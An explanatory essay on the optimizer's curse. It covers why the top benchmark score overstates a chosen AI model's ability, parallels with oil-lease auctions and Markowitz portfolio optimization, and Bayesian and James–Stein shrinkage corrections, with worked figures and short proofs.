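# The optimizer's curse in choosing AI models by benchmark score, and whether the shrinkage remedies of finance carry over

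## What is the optimizer's curse, and why do unbiased scores not prevent it?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than it looked. It affects anyone who estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate and believes that estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. They showed that a person who chooses this way should expect disappointment on average even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

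AI developers routinely run several language models, prompt wordings, or checkpoints (saved copies of one model from different points in its training) on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and keep whichever scores highest. Investors had the same problem much earlier, because a portfolio built on estimated returns puts the most money into the assets with the most favorable estimates. Finance has two well-known remedies. One is to ignore the estimates and put an equal share of the money into every asset. The other is shrinkage, which moves each noisy estimate part of the way toward a steadier reference value, such as the average of all the estimates.

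It is unclear whether either answer would help with AI models, partly because "help" could mean getting a more accurate score for the chosen model or choosing a better model.

### Overstatement and selection loss

A candidate is one of the options being compared, whether a model, a checkpoint, a prompt, an asset or a trading strategy. An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A candidate's measured score is its average on the items it attempted. Its true value is the average it would get over unlimited fresh items or, for an asset, what it would earn on average. The winner is the candidate with the highest measured score, though another candidate may have a higher true value.

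The size of the optimizer's curse is the overstatement, the average amount by which the winner's measured score exceeds its true value. The selection loss is the true value lost by choosing the winner instead of the available candidate with the highest true value.

Suppose a company picks a model that scored 80% on a benchmark but would really solve 76% of such tasks. The company's forecast is four points too high. If no other model on its list would solve more than 76%, the company has still made the best choice, and the selection loss is zero. If a rejected model would solve 79%, the selection loss is three points.

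Subtracting four points from every model's score would correct this company's forecast, but the company would still buy the same model because the order would not change. The statistician Gelman (2026) says explicitly in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of the result and does not mean that the optimizer is deciding badly. The company may well be right to pick the top scorer, even though it would be a mistake to believe that model's score.

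### Why the top score is too high on average

In a small example from Smith and Winkler, two candidates have the same true value. Each measured score is too high or too low by a fixed amount, say two points, with equal chances and independently of the other. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one score is too high, so the winner's score is two points too high. In the fourth, both scores are too low, so the winner's score is two points too low. On average, the winning score is therefore (2 + 2 + 2 − 2) / 4 = 1 point too high.

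Yet each candidate's own score is unbiased, since it is high in two of the four outcomes and low in the other two. Choosing the higher scorer discards some of the low scores. When the first candidate scores low and the second scores high, the second wins and nobody quotes the first one's score. An unbiased score is correct on average for a candidate picked in advance, but this doesn't guarantee that it is correct on average for a candidate picked because it scored high.

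The same holds for any number of candidates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let V be a measured score and μ a true value, and let w be the winner and b the truly best candidate.

1. The winner has the highest measured score, so V(w) is at least V(b).
2. The best candidate has the highest true value, so μ(w) is at most μ(b).
3. Together these mean that the winner's error, V(w) − μ(w), is at least as large as the best candidate's error, V(b) − μ(b).
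4. The identity of b does not depend on how the test went, so its error averages zero. The winner's error must then average zero or more.

The average is strictly above zero whenever another candidate has some chance of scoring ahead of b by luck. The proof does not require normal distributions, equally noisy scores or independent errors, although correlation between the errors affects the size of the overstatement.

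Error bars do not correct for the optimizer's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, a study of public rankings of language models, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out that sorting the scores creates a selection effect that no single model's standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its score) can capture. An error bar of plus or minus two points is based on the assumption that a score is as likely to be too high as too low. That is reasonable for a model chosen at random, but the score at the top of the list is more likely to be too high.

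### How the overstatement grows with the number of candidates

In Smith and Winkler's main illustration, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. Measured in standard deviations, this gap does not depend on the units or on the options' common true value. For any three equally good candidates with independent, equally noisy, normal scores, the highest score therefore overstates the true value by an average of 85% of the standard deviation of one score.

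For n candidates of this kind, the expected maximum in standard deviations is the integral of x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ over all x, where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The maximum is at x when one of the n draws lands there, which gives n · φ(x), and the other n − 1 draws fall below it, which gives Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹.

Smith and Winkler's figures cover up to ten candidates. For larger groups, the expected maximum can be calculated from the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws, which is exactly twice as large because the normal distribution is symmetrical (Cook, 2022, *Order statistics for normal distributions*). *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) puts that gap at 5.015 for 100 draws, so the expected maximum is 2.51.

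| Equally good candidates | Overstatement, in standard deviations of one score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Going from one candidate to ten raises the expected overestimate of the winner's score by 1.54 standard deviations, and the next ninety candidates add less than one more.

Suppose ten models each truly solve 70% of tasks, and each attempts its own 500 items, the number in the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The standard error of a score is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or about 2.05 percentage points. The expected overstatement of the top score is 1.54 times that, or roughly 3.2 points. The top score should therefore be near 73.2% and, by symmetry, the bottom score near 66.8%, a spread of more than six points among models of identical ability.

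If the winner then attempts 500 fresh items, its expected score is 70%. The selection loss in this example is zero because all the models are equally good. With a hundred such models, the top score would be about 75.1%. Quadrupling the test to 2,000 items per model would halve the standard error, but the winner of ten would still score about 1.6 points too high. In practice, the models usually attempt the same items, so their errors are correlated and these figures would change.

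### What happens when the candidates really differ

Overstatement is greatest when all candidates have the same true value. As the gaps between their true values widen, the best candidate wins more often, and its winning score becomes more like the score of a candidate picked in advance. If the best candidate always won, the overstatement would disappear.

Smith and Winkler (2006) estimated the overstatement for three candidates with evenly spaced true values, but an error in the simulation made their figures wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants drew attention to the problem, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. With neighbouring candidates one standard deviation apart, the corrected overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original paper. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's lecture notes.

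| Gap between neighbours | Overstatement (corrected) | Chance that the best candidate wins | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.46 | 78% | 0.29 |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |

Gaps, overstatement and selection loss are all in standard deviations of one score. Smith and Winkler did not publish the last column, but it can be calculated from their numbers. The overstatement is the amount by which the top score exceeds the best candidate's true value, plus the amount by which the best candidate's true value exceeds the winner's true value. The second amount is the selection loss. The withdrawn 2006 figures match the first amount, so subtracting them from the corrected figures gives the selection loss.

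As the candidates' true values spread out, the overstatement falls steadily, while the selection loss rises from zero to about a third of a standard deviation and then falls again. The loss rises at first because each mistake matters more when the gaps between candidates are wider, and it falls later because mistakes become rare. The size of the overstatement is therefore a poor guide to the selection loss, but it does set an upper limit. With unbiased scores, the top score cannot average less than the best candidate's true value, so the selection loss can never be larger than the overstatement.

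On the 500-item benchmark, a gap of one standard deviation means three models that truly solve about 68%, 70% and 72% of tasks. The winner's score would be about 1.1 points too high on average. The best model would miss the top score about 27% of the time, and the model chosen instead would be roughly 2.4 points worse. Averaged over all choices, right and wrong, the selection loss would be around 0.7 points.

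### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than its name. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why the industry had earned so little on its drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, retells their argument. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts. The experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most. The winner is therefore likely to have overestimated the oil. The engineers wrote that a bidder who beats two or three rivals may feel fine, but one who beats fifty should feel "ill." *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 article, tested their hypothesis in a formal model and found that it held much more generally.

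Selecting the highest estimate can produce an overestimate even when the estimates are too low on average. Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Thaler distinguishes two meanings of "winner's curse". In the first, the winning bid exceeds what the prize is worth, so the winner loses money. In the second, the prize is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit. The distinction matters for the oil leases because the evidence that bidders lost money is mixed. One study that Thaler cites found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, while another, using a lower discount rate, concluded that the companies would have made money.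 Even in the second study, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

The milder meaning is the optimizer's curse applied to auctions. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, while someone choosing an AI model has one estimate for each of many models. In both cases, the highest estimate decides the outcome and is too high on average. Bidders also face a strategic problem that someone picking a prompt doesn't, because they have to outbid each other. A bidder who understands the curse has to work out how far to lower a bid without losing every sale.

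In 1974, Brown applied the argument to investment decisions within a firm. A company that considers many projects adopts the ones with high projected returns. According to Rasmusen's (1992) summary, the projections for adopted projects look over-optimistic because projects with low projections never go ahead. In 1984, Harrison and March extended the argument to any decision with many alternatives or great uncertainty, under the name "postdecision surprise". Thaler illustrates their result with a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more people it interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations.

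In 2006, Smith and Winkler adopted the language of postdecision surprise and proposed a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with prior expectations. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently published a similar analysis of decision trees the following year. Gelman says other authors have cited that analysis three times in nearly twenty years.

Work on AI often calls this effect the winner's curse, a term from auctions. Xu and colleagues define it on a leaderboard as the expected score error of the top-ranked model, which is the amount by which its score overstates its ability on average. They also extend the idea to lower ranks, since among equally good models the scores near the top are too high and those near the bottom are too low. Keeping a benchmark private makes it harder for vendors to tune their models to it but does not remove the effect, which comes from the luck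 of which tasks are in the test.

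## How does optimising a portfolio on estimated returns overstate its value?

In finance, the optimizer's curse is best known from mean-variance optimization, a method for dividing money among assets that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. Its inputs are each asset's expected return (what it earns on average), the variance of that return (the square of its standard deviation), and the covariance of each pair of assets, which measures how far their returns rise and fall together. Covariances matter because two assets that tend to fall at the same time make a riskier portfolio than two that don't.

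The investor chooses weights, the share of the money to put into each asset. The best weights maximize

value = expected return − (g/2) × variance,

where both terms describe the whole portfolio and g is the investor's risk aversion. A cautious investor has a high g and gives up more return to avoid risk. All returns here are in excess of what cash pays, so holding only cash has a value of zero. A portfolio with a value of 0.5% a month is as attractive to the investor as a guaranteed 0.5% a month on top of the cash rate.

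With one risky asset, the best weight is the expected return divided by g times the variance. With several assets, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ/g, where μ is the list of expected returns and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. A weight above 100% means borrowing to invest, and a negative weight means short selling, a bet that the price will fall.

Nobody knows the true μ or Σ. In the plug-in approach, the investor estimates them from past returns and treats the estimates as correct. The portfolio's measured value is calculated from those estimates, while its true value is calculated from the true μ and Σ using the same weights.

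### An example with one risky asset

Suppose an investor with g = 3 can hold cash or one fund, which truly earns an average of 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 5%. The best weight on the fund is two thirds, and the value is 0.17% a month. The investor knows the standard deviation but has to estimate the return, and the estimate is equally likely to be half a percentage point too high or too low. An error of this size is realistic, because the standard error of an average over ten years of monthly returns is 5% / √120, or 0.46 percentage points.

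| Estimated return | Weight in the fund | Measured value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (too high) | 133% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| 0.0% (too low) | 0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Average of the two | 67% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| 0.5% (correct) | 67% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

When the estimate is too high, the investor borrows to buy more of the fund, and the extra risk cancels the benefit. When the estimate is too low, the investor stays in cash and misses the fund's return. The measured value averages 0.33% and the true value averages zero, even though the estimates are right on average.

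The overstatement in this example arises because the investor invests more in the risky asset when its estimated return is too high and less when it is too low. It can't come from picking the luckiest of many assets, since there is only one risky asset.

### Michaud's charge of error maximization

With several assets, estimation errors also affect which assets get the money. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the main problem with mean-variance optimization is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. In *Efficient Asset Management* (1998), he described the process as turning small input errors into large output errors. An optimizer gives large weights to assets with high estimated returns and low estimated risks, and these are disproportionately the assets whose returns the investor has overestimated and whose risks they have underestimated.

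Windcliff and Boyle (2003), in *The 1/n pension investment puzzle*, give an example using five funds typical of American pension plans. They treated one set of returns and covariances as the truth, simulated five years of monthly returns from it, and ran an optimizer that allowed no short selling on the resulting estimates. A fund of small-company stocks with a true expected return of 9.7% a year happened to average 18.3% in the simulated data. The optimizer put 61% of the money into it, although the best portfolio for the same investor under the true returns and covariances held none.

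The chosen portfolio had an estimated return of 16.7% a year, about six points above its true expected return of 10.5%. The best portfolio would have earned only slightly more, 10.7%, but with a standard deviation of 11.6% instead of 15.9%, so most of the harm from the wrong weights was extra risk.

Michaud still considered optimization better than many ad hoc methods at combining an investor's goals, constraints and information. He recommended adjusting the inputs and adding sensible constraints rather than abandoning it.

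### How large is the overstatement?

The overstatement has a simple formula if the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the expected returns, using T independent months of data. If an asset has true expected return m and variance v, its estimated return is m + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance v/T.

1. The investor's weight is (m + e) / (gv).
2. The measured value is (m + e)² / (2gv). Since e averages zero, (m + e)² averages m² + v/T, so the measured value averages (m²/v + 1/T) / (2g).
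3. The true value is the weight times m, minus the same risk penalty as before: m(m + e) / (gv) − (m + e)² / (2gv). This averages (m²/v − 1/T) / (2g).

The quantity m²/v is the asset's squared Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is excess return divided by standard deviation, a common measure of how well an investment rewards risk. For N uncorrelated assets the values simply add up, and so do the squared Sharpe ratios. Their sum, S, is the squared Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio. Correlated assets give the same result, because an investor who knows the covariances can regroup them into N uncorrelated portfolios and optimize over those. On average, then:

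- measured value = (S + N/T) / (2g)
- true value = (S − N/T) / (2g)
- overstatement = N / (gT)

Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, derive the formula for the true value, and Paulsen and Söhl (2016), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, prove the result for the whole gap. The best possible portfolio has a value of S/(2g), exactly halfway between the measured and true values. The measured value therefore exceeds this by N/(2gT), which is half of the overstatement. The other half is the selection loss, the value the investor gives up by holding the wrong weights. Paulsen and Söhl call the first half "noise fit" and the second "estimation error".

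The overstatement doubles if the investor considers twice as many assets and halves if they have twice as many months of data. It is smaller for more risk-averse investors because they put less money at risk. It does not depend on S, so it is the same however good the assets are.

The investor knows N, g and T, so subtracting N/(gT) from the measured value gives a forecast that is right on average. The investor would still hold the same portfolio after this correction. It can change a decision only when the options have different numbers of assets, because it penalizes the larger ones more. Paulsen and Söhl show that the Akaike information criterion, a standard statistic for comparing models with different numbers of parameters, makes the same correction.

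### When is the optimized portfolio worse than cash?

The true value is negative whenever S is less than N/T. Suppose an investor with g = 3 has ten years of monthly returns on 25 assets, and the best portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2. Then S is 0.04, while N/T is 25/120, or about 0.21. The best portfolio is worth 0.67% a month. The plug-in portfolio has an average measured value of 4.14% and an average true value of −2.81%.

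| Months of data | Measured value | True value | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.61% | −6.28% | 13.89 |
| 120 | 4.14% | −2.81% | 6.94 |
| 240 | 2.40% | −1.07% | 3.47 |
| 480 | 1.53% | −0.20% | 1.74 |
| 625 | 1.33% | 0.00% | 1.33 |
| 1,200 | 1.01% | 0.32% | 0.69 |

A portfolio with a negative value can still make money on average. With 120 months of data, the plug-in portfolio's true expected return is 1.33% a month, the same as the best portfolio's. But its variance is about six times as large on average, and the penalty for that much risk is 4.14%. The investor knowingly accepts the risk because the estimated expected return is 8.28%.

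The true value turns positive only after 625 months, or 52 years. Even then, the measured value is twice what the best portfolio is worth. Using such a long history may not help, because old returns can be a poor guide to current ones. Broadie (1993), in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, tested American stock and bond returns from 1926 to 1988. With more than 360 months of data, he found strong evidence that the returns' statistical properties had changed.

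Part of the damage comes from taking too large a position. The Sharpe ratio is unaffected by position size, since doubling every weight doubles both the return and the standard deviation. In the 25-asset example, the chosen portfolio's measured monthly Sharpe ratio would average about 0.49 and its true one about 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the best portfolio. The investor has therefore also chosen a poor mix of assets. Because 0.08 is above zero, a small enough holding of the same mix would still beat cash.

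Paulsen and Söhl also correct the Sharpe ratio, by subtracting k/(Tρ) from the measured annual ratio ρ. Here T is now in years, and k is the number of adjustable parameters that affect the ratio. A strategy with five such parameters and a measured ratio of 1 over ten years should be expected to achieve about 0.5.

These figures assume that the investor knows the covariances. Kan and Zhou calculate that the 25-asset investor loses 521% of the best portfolio's value from errors in the expected returns alone. Estimating the covariances as well raises the loss to 1,168% and lowers the true value to about −7.1% a month. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, found a similar result under different assumptions, with a simulated value of −81% a year for 25 assets, 120 months and the same risk aversion.

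### What simulations found

Researchers had seen the problem in simulations long before they had these formulas. *Equity Optimization Issues* describes such a simulation, in which a "referee" who knows the true returns and covariances gives an analyst random returns drawn from them. The analyst optimizes a portfolio on those returns, and the referee scores it using the true figures. They repeat this many times.

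According to *The Distribution of the Sample Minimum-Variance Frontier*, Frankfurter, Phillips and Seagle (1971) used three stocks and found that very inefficient portfolios often looked efficient in the data used to choose them. Jobson and Korkie (1981) used twenty stocks and found that, with a typical length of return history, the measured mean and variance of the optimized portfolio were very poor guides to its later performance. Even an equally weighted portfolio could do significantly better. Michaud and Michaud (2007), in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, repeated the exercise with ten years of simulated monthly returns for twenty large American stocks. Some of the resulting sets of "optimal" portfolios covered only about half the original range of risk, while others went well beyond it.

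Broadie's study shows most clearly where the overstatement comes from. An efficient frontier is a curve showing the highest expected return available at each level of risk. Broadie compared three curves:

- The true frontier uses the true returns and covariances, so it shows the best portfolios available.
- The estimated frontier shows the portfolios that look best on the estimates, plotted at their estimated risk and return.
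- The actual frontier shows those same portfolios at their true risk and return.

An investor can see only the estimated frontier, which lies above the true one on average. The actual frontier can't lie above the true one.

Broadie's first example simulates 24 months of returns for five securities whose true expected returns range from 0.6% to 2.2% a month. The third security had a true expected return of 1.4%, but its simulated returns averaged 4.2%. An investor who wanted the highest return and ignored risk would therefore have put everything into it. The estimated return would have been 2.8 percentage points too high, and the investor would have given up 0.8 points a month by not choosing the security with the highest expected return.

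Broadie then repeated the simulation 10,000 times for different numbers of securities, without short selling or borrowing. The figures below are for 48 months of data. They show smaller errors than an ordinary investor would face, because Broadie first moved every estimated return halfway to its true value.

| Securities | Overstatement of annual return, moderate risk aversion | Overstatement of annual return, risk ignored |
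|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 6.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 9.8 points |
| 40 | 10.6 points | 11.9 points |

The true expected return of the best security was 26.4% a year, so an error of ten points is very large. The estimates also understated risk. For the moderately risk-averse investor with 40 securities, the true monthly standard deviation was half a point higher than estimated.

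### Do wrong weights matter much?

Wrong weights do not always make a bad portfolio. If two funds are nearly identical, a small error can move all the money from one to the other without doing much harm. Broadie found that portfolios with quite different holdings could have nearly the same risk and return. In 2006, Kritzman used two examples to dismiss error maximization as hype. One was a portfolio spread across eight countries' stock markets, whose expected returns were almost equal.

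In a comment on Kritzman's paper, Michaud (2019) simulated both examples with 60 months of data. In the eight-country case, at the middle of three levels of risk aversion, the best portfolio had an annual value of 3.3, while optimized portfolios averaged 1.3. The loss is substantial even among close substitutes, though Michaud runs a company that sells a rival method. The bias itself is less disputed. *Error Maximization*, a chapter for practitioners, calls extreme sensitivity to input errors a fallacy, but still says that optimizers put too much into overestimated assets and that adding assets usually makes this worse.

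### Errors in means and errors in variances

Expected returns are much harder to estimate than risks. Broadie considers two securities with expected monthly returns of 1.5% and 1.0%, standard deviations of 7%, and a correlation of 0.5. An investor would need 321 months of data, almost 27 years, for a 90% chance of telling which has the higher expected return. Less than five years of data would be enough to tell apart standard deviations of 7% and 6%.

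Errors in expected returns can also do more damage than errors in variances or covariances. Chopra and Ziemba (1993), in *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice*, introduced errors into each of these estimates for ten randomly chosen stocks from the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using monthly returns from 1980 to 1989. They measured the loss as the riskless return needed to make up for it. Errors in the means did more than ten times the harm of errors in the variances, and more than twenty times the harm of errors in the covariances. In Broadie's simulations of a moderately risk-averse investor with 48 months of data, halving the errors in estimated means reduced the typical error in the portfolio's expected return from 0.48 to 0.28 percentage points a month, while halving the errors in standard deviations reduced it only to 0.47.

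Kan and Zhou object that this ranking depends on having plenty of data per asset. With 10 assets, 480 months of data and a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, errors in means reduce the best portfolio's value by 52% and errors in the covariance matrix reduce it by under 3%, which fits Chopra and Ziemba's finding. With 25 assets, 60 months of data and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, covariance errors reduce it by 337%, more than the 260% from errors in means. The two kinds of error make each other worse, and together they reduce it by 1,900%.

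### Portfolio weights and single picks

Portfolio weights vary continuously. If one asset's estimated return rises slightly, an unconstrained investor buys slightly more of it, so every error in an estimate changes the portfolio. A company choosing an AI model usually picks only one, so an error in a score affects the choice only if it changes which model ranks first.

This is why the overstatement for a single pick shrinks as the candidates' true values move apart, while the overstatement for the unconstrained portfolio stays at N/(gT) whatever the true returns are. The portfolio's overstatement also grows faster with the number of options. Going from 50 assets to 100 doubles it, but going from 50 equally good candidates to 100 raises the overstatement of the winner's score by only about a ninth.

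Another difference is that the plug-in investor has a selection loss of N/(2gT) even when all the assets are equally good, whereas someone choosing among equally good AI models has none. The best portfolio would spread the money among the assets, but the investor makes large bets on estimated differences that don't exist.

Broadie's investor who ignores risk is the closest match to someone choosing a model, because both put everything into the option with the highest estimate. Most investors can instead respond to noisy estimates by making smaller bets, which improves the portfolio even if the ranking of the assets stays the same, but a company that needs one model can't do this.

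## How does shrinkage work, and when does it remove the overstatement exactly?

A company that picks a single model can still correct the score it expects from that model. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing how common each true value is among candidates of this kind. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the measured score to give a posterior distribution, the probability of each possible true value given that score. The mean of this distribution, called the posterior mean, is the shrunken score.

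### Deriving the shrinkage weight

Suppose the true values of a certain kind of model are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ². A model with true value μ gets a measured score x equal to μ plus normal noise with mean zero and variance σ².

1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density at μ is proportional to the prior density at μ times the density of a score of x for a model with that true value.
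2. Both densities are normal curves, so the logarithm of their product is a constant minus (μ − m)²/(2τ²) minus (x − μ)²/(2σ²).
3. This is quadratic in μ, which means that the posterior is also normal and that its mean is at its peak.
4. At the peak the slope is zero, so (μ − m)/τ² = (x − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the result:

posterior mean = m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage weight w is the share of the measured distance from m that shrinkage keeps. It equals the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance σ². The posterior variance is wσ².

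For example, the prior might have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 4 points. On a 500-item benchmark, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.05 points, so w is 16/(16 + 4.2), or 0.79, and a score of 80% shrinks to 77.9%. On a 50-item benchmark, the noise variance is ten times as large, so w falls to 0.28 and the same score shrinks to 72.8%.

### Why the rule for choosing doesn't matter

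If the prior is right, the posterior mean of the chosen candidate is correct on average, however the choice was made. The proof does not assume normal distributions. Let V be the full list of measured scores, and let c be the candidate that some rule picks based on V.

1. A candidate's posterior mean is its average true value over all the cases that would have produced exactly the scores V.
2. The rule uses only V, so it picks the same candidate c in every one of those cases.
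3. The average true value of c over those cases is therefore its posterior mean, and the average error is zero.
4. This holds for every possible V, so the error is also zero when averaged over all of them.

Shrunken scores stay unbiased whether the rule is to choose the highest score, the third highest or anything else that depends only on the scores. Raw scores can become biased under such a rule. In a passage quoted by a commenter on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler explain that a raw score is unbiased for a given true value, whereas a shrunken score is unbiased for a given set of scores. The second property is the relevant one because the decision maker knows the scores but not the true values when choosing.

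The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this result in 1994, surprising many people who were used to correcting for selection. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates it with a simulation of drug compounds. Each run had ten compounds, with true effects drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise variance was 4, so w should be 0.2. Senn picked one compound at random in each of 500 runs, and the one with the highest measured effect in each of another 500. A line fitted to true against measured effects had a slope of 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners.

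The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but the weight stays the same. The same weight makes a larger correction in a larger pool because the winner's score is higher on average, and shrinking a higher score to 20% of its value removes more points. In Senn's setting, the highest of ten measured effects averages 3.44 and shrinks to 0.69, a cut of 2.75. The highest of a hundred would average about 5.6 and lose about 4.5.

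The proof requires the posterior to take account of all the scores. If the candidates are independent and the prior is known, the other scores provide no further information about the winner once its own score is known. They matter when the candidates have something unknown in common, such as a chemical structure that makes a whole group of compounds more or less effective. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, reworked Senn's example with half of the variance in true effects shared by the group. If the winner of ten measures 3.25, shrinking that score alone gives 0.65, but the correct figure given that it was the highest is 0.40, because nine other compounds scoring below 3.25 suggests a weak group. When the noise is more strongly shared than the true effects, shrinking the winner's score alone gives a figure that is too low.

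The guarantee also holds only on average over candidates drawn from the prior. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) describes these draws as a universe of trials defined by the chosen prior. For one fixed set of true values, the average error may not be zero. In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are each worth exactly zero. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance equal to the noise variance, shrinkage only halves the overstatement, from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.42.

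Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows that the right prediction can depend on how cases are collected. In one example, students' true abilities have mean 0 and variance 1, their test scores add noise of variance 1, and colleges admit anyone who scores above zero. A college professor should predict an ability of 0.5 for an admitted student who scored 1, the same as if there were no admission rule. If every student could instead resit the test until they scored above zero, and only that passing score were recorded, the right prediction for a score of 1 would be about 0.10.

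*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for product experiments at Meta. Ordinary shrinkage is enough for a collection of different product changes that passed a launch test, but not for one change tested repeatedly when the analyst uses only the successful tests. It is likewise not enough for a developer who reruns one model and keeps only its best run.

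### What happens when the prior is wrong

If the assumed prior mean is d points too high, every shrunken score is (1 − w)d points too high. An error in the assumed spread changes the weight w, which causes the largest errors for candidates far from the mean, as winners usually are.

Suppose the true scores of ten models come from a prior with mean 70 and standard deviation 4, and the measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 4, roughly what a 130-item test would give. The correct weight on each measured score is then 0.5. The winner's measured score averages 78.70, and its true score averages 74.35.

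| Assumed prior | Weight | Average forecast for the winner | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: mean 70, SD 4 | 0.5 | 74.35 | 0.00 |
| Mean too high: 74 | 0.5 | 76.35 | +2.00 |
| Mean too low: 66 | 0.5 | 72.35 | −2.00 |
| Spread too wide: SD 8 | 0.8 | 76.96 | +2.61 |
| Spread too narrow: SD 2 | 0.2 | 71.74 | −2.61 |
| No shrinkage | 1.0 | 78.70 | +4.35 |

Shrinking with any of the four wrong priors gives a smaller average error than not shrinking. If the prior's spread is right, the raw score is the better forecast only when the prior mean is off by more than 8.7 points.

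The shape of the prior can be wrong too. If a few candidates are far better than a normal distribution makes likely, shrinkage cuts their scores too much. Mudd and colleagues let the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments by giving each experiment its own adjustment to the prior variance. In their simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was correct, but the adjustable version was more robust to wrong priors and beat the raw estimates in every setting they considered.

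### Estimating the prior from the candidates

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the same scores they shrink. The average score estimates m. The variance of the measured scores estimates τ² + σ², because the scores combine real differences with noise. Subtracting the known noise variance, σ², gives an estimate of τ².

The best-known version is the James–Stein estimator, which Charles Stein and his student Willard James published in 1961. For N candidates with average score x̄ and equal, independent noise, the form that shrinks toward the average is

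shrunken score = x̄ + (1 − (N − 3)σ²/S)(x − x̄),

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from x̄. The expression in the first pair of brackets is an estimate of w. The original form shrinks toward a value fixed in advance and has N − 2 in place of N − 3.

On a 500-item benchmark, σ² is about 4.2. If ten models' scores have an S of 90, the weight is 1 − 7 × 4.2/90, or 0.67. If S were only 25, the weight would be −0.18, which would reverse the ranking. Efron and Morris (1975) therefore replace negative weights with zero in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. All ten models then get the same shrunken score, since their original scores differ by no more than noise alone would produce.

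Tweedie's formula does not assume a normal prior. It adds to each score the noise variance times the slope of log p at that score, where p is the density of all the measured scores. Above the peak of p the slope is negative, so the formula lowers high scores. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) presents it as a way to correct the largest few of many estimates. With a normal prior, the formula reduces to m + w(x − m). However, it requires estimating the whole density curve from the scores. Efron says that empirical Bayes methods need large numbers of parallel problems to be effective, which a shortlist of five models does not provide.

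### Why James–Stein guarantees nothing for the winner

James and Stein proved that their original estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores for any set of three or more true values. The version that shrinks toward the average needs at least four. James and Stein's result shocked statisticians because it does not depend on any prior being right. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, gives a short proof for the original estimator, with the noise variance set to 1.

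1. For any set of estimates, the expected total squared error is the expected sum of (x − estimate)², minus N, plus twice the sum of the covariances between each estimate and its own score.
2. With normal noise, each covariance equals the average rate at which the estimate changes as its score changes.
3. For James–Stein, these terms combine to N − (N − 2)² × E(1/S), where E(1/S) is the average of 1/S.
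4. The raw scores have a total of N, which is always larger.

Having to estimate the prior variance increases the error modestly. With ten candidates and a prior variance equal to the noise variance, the total squared error, in units of the noise variance, averages 10 for raw scores, 6 for James–Stein and 5 for someone who knows the prior.

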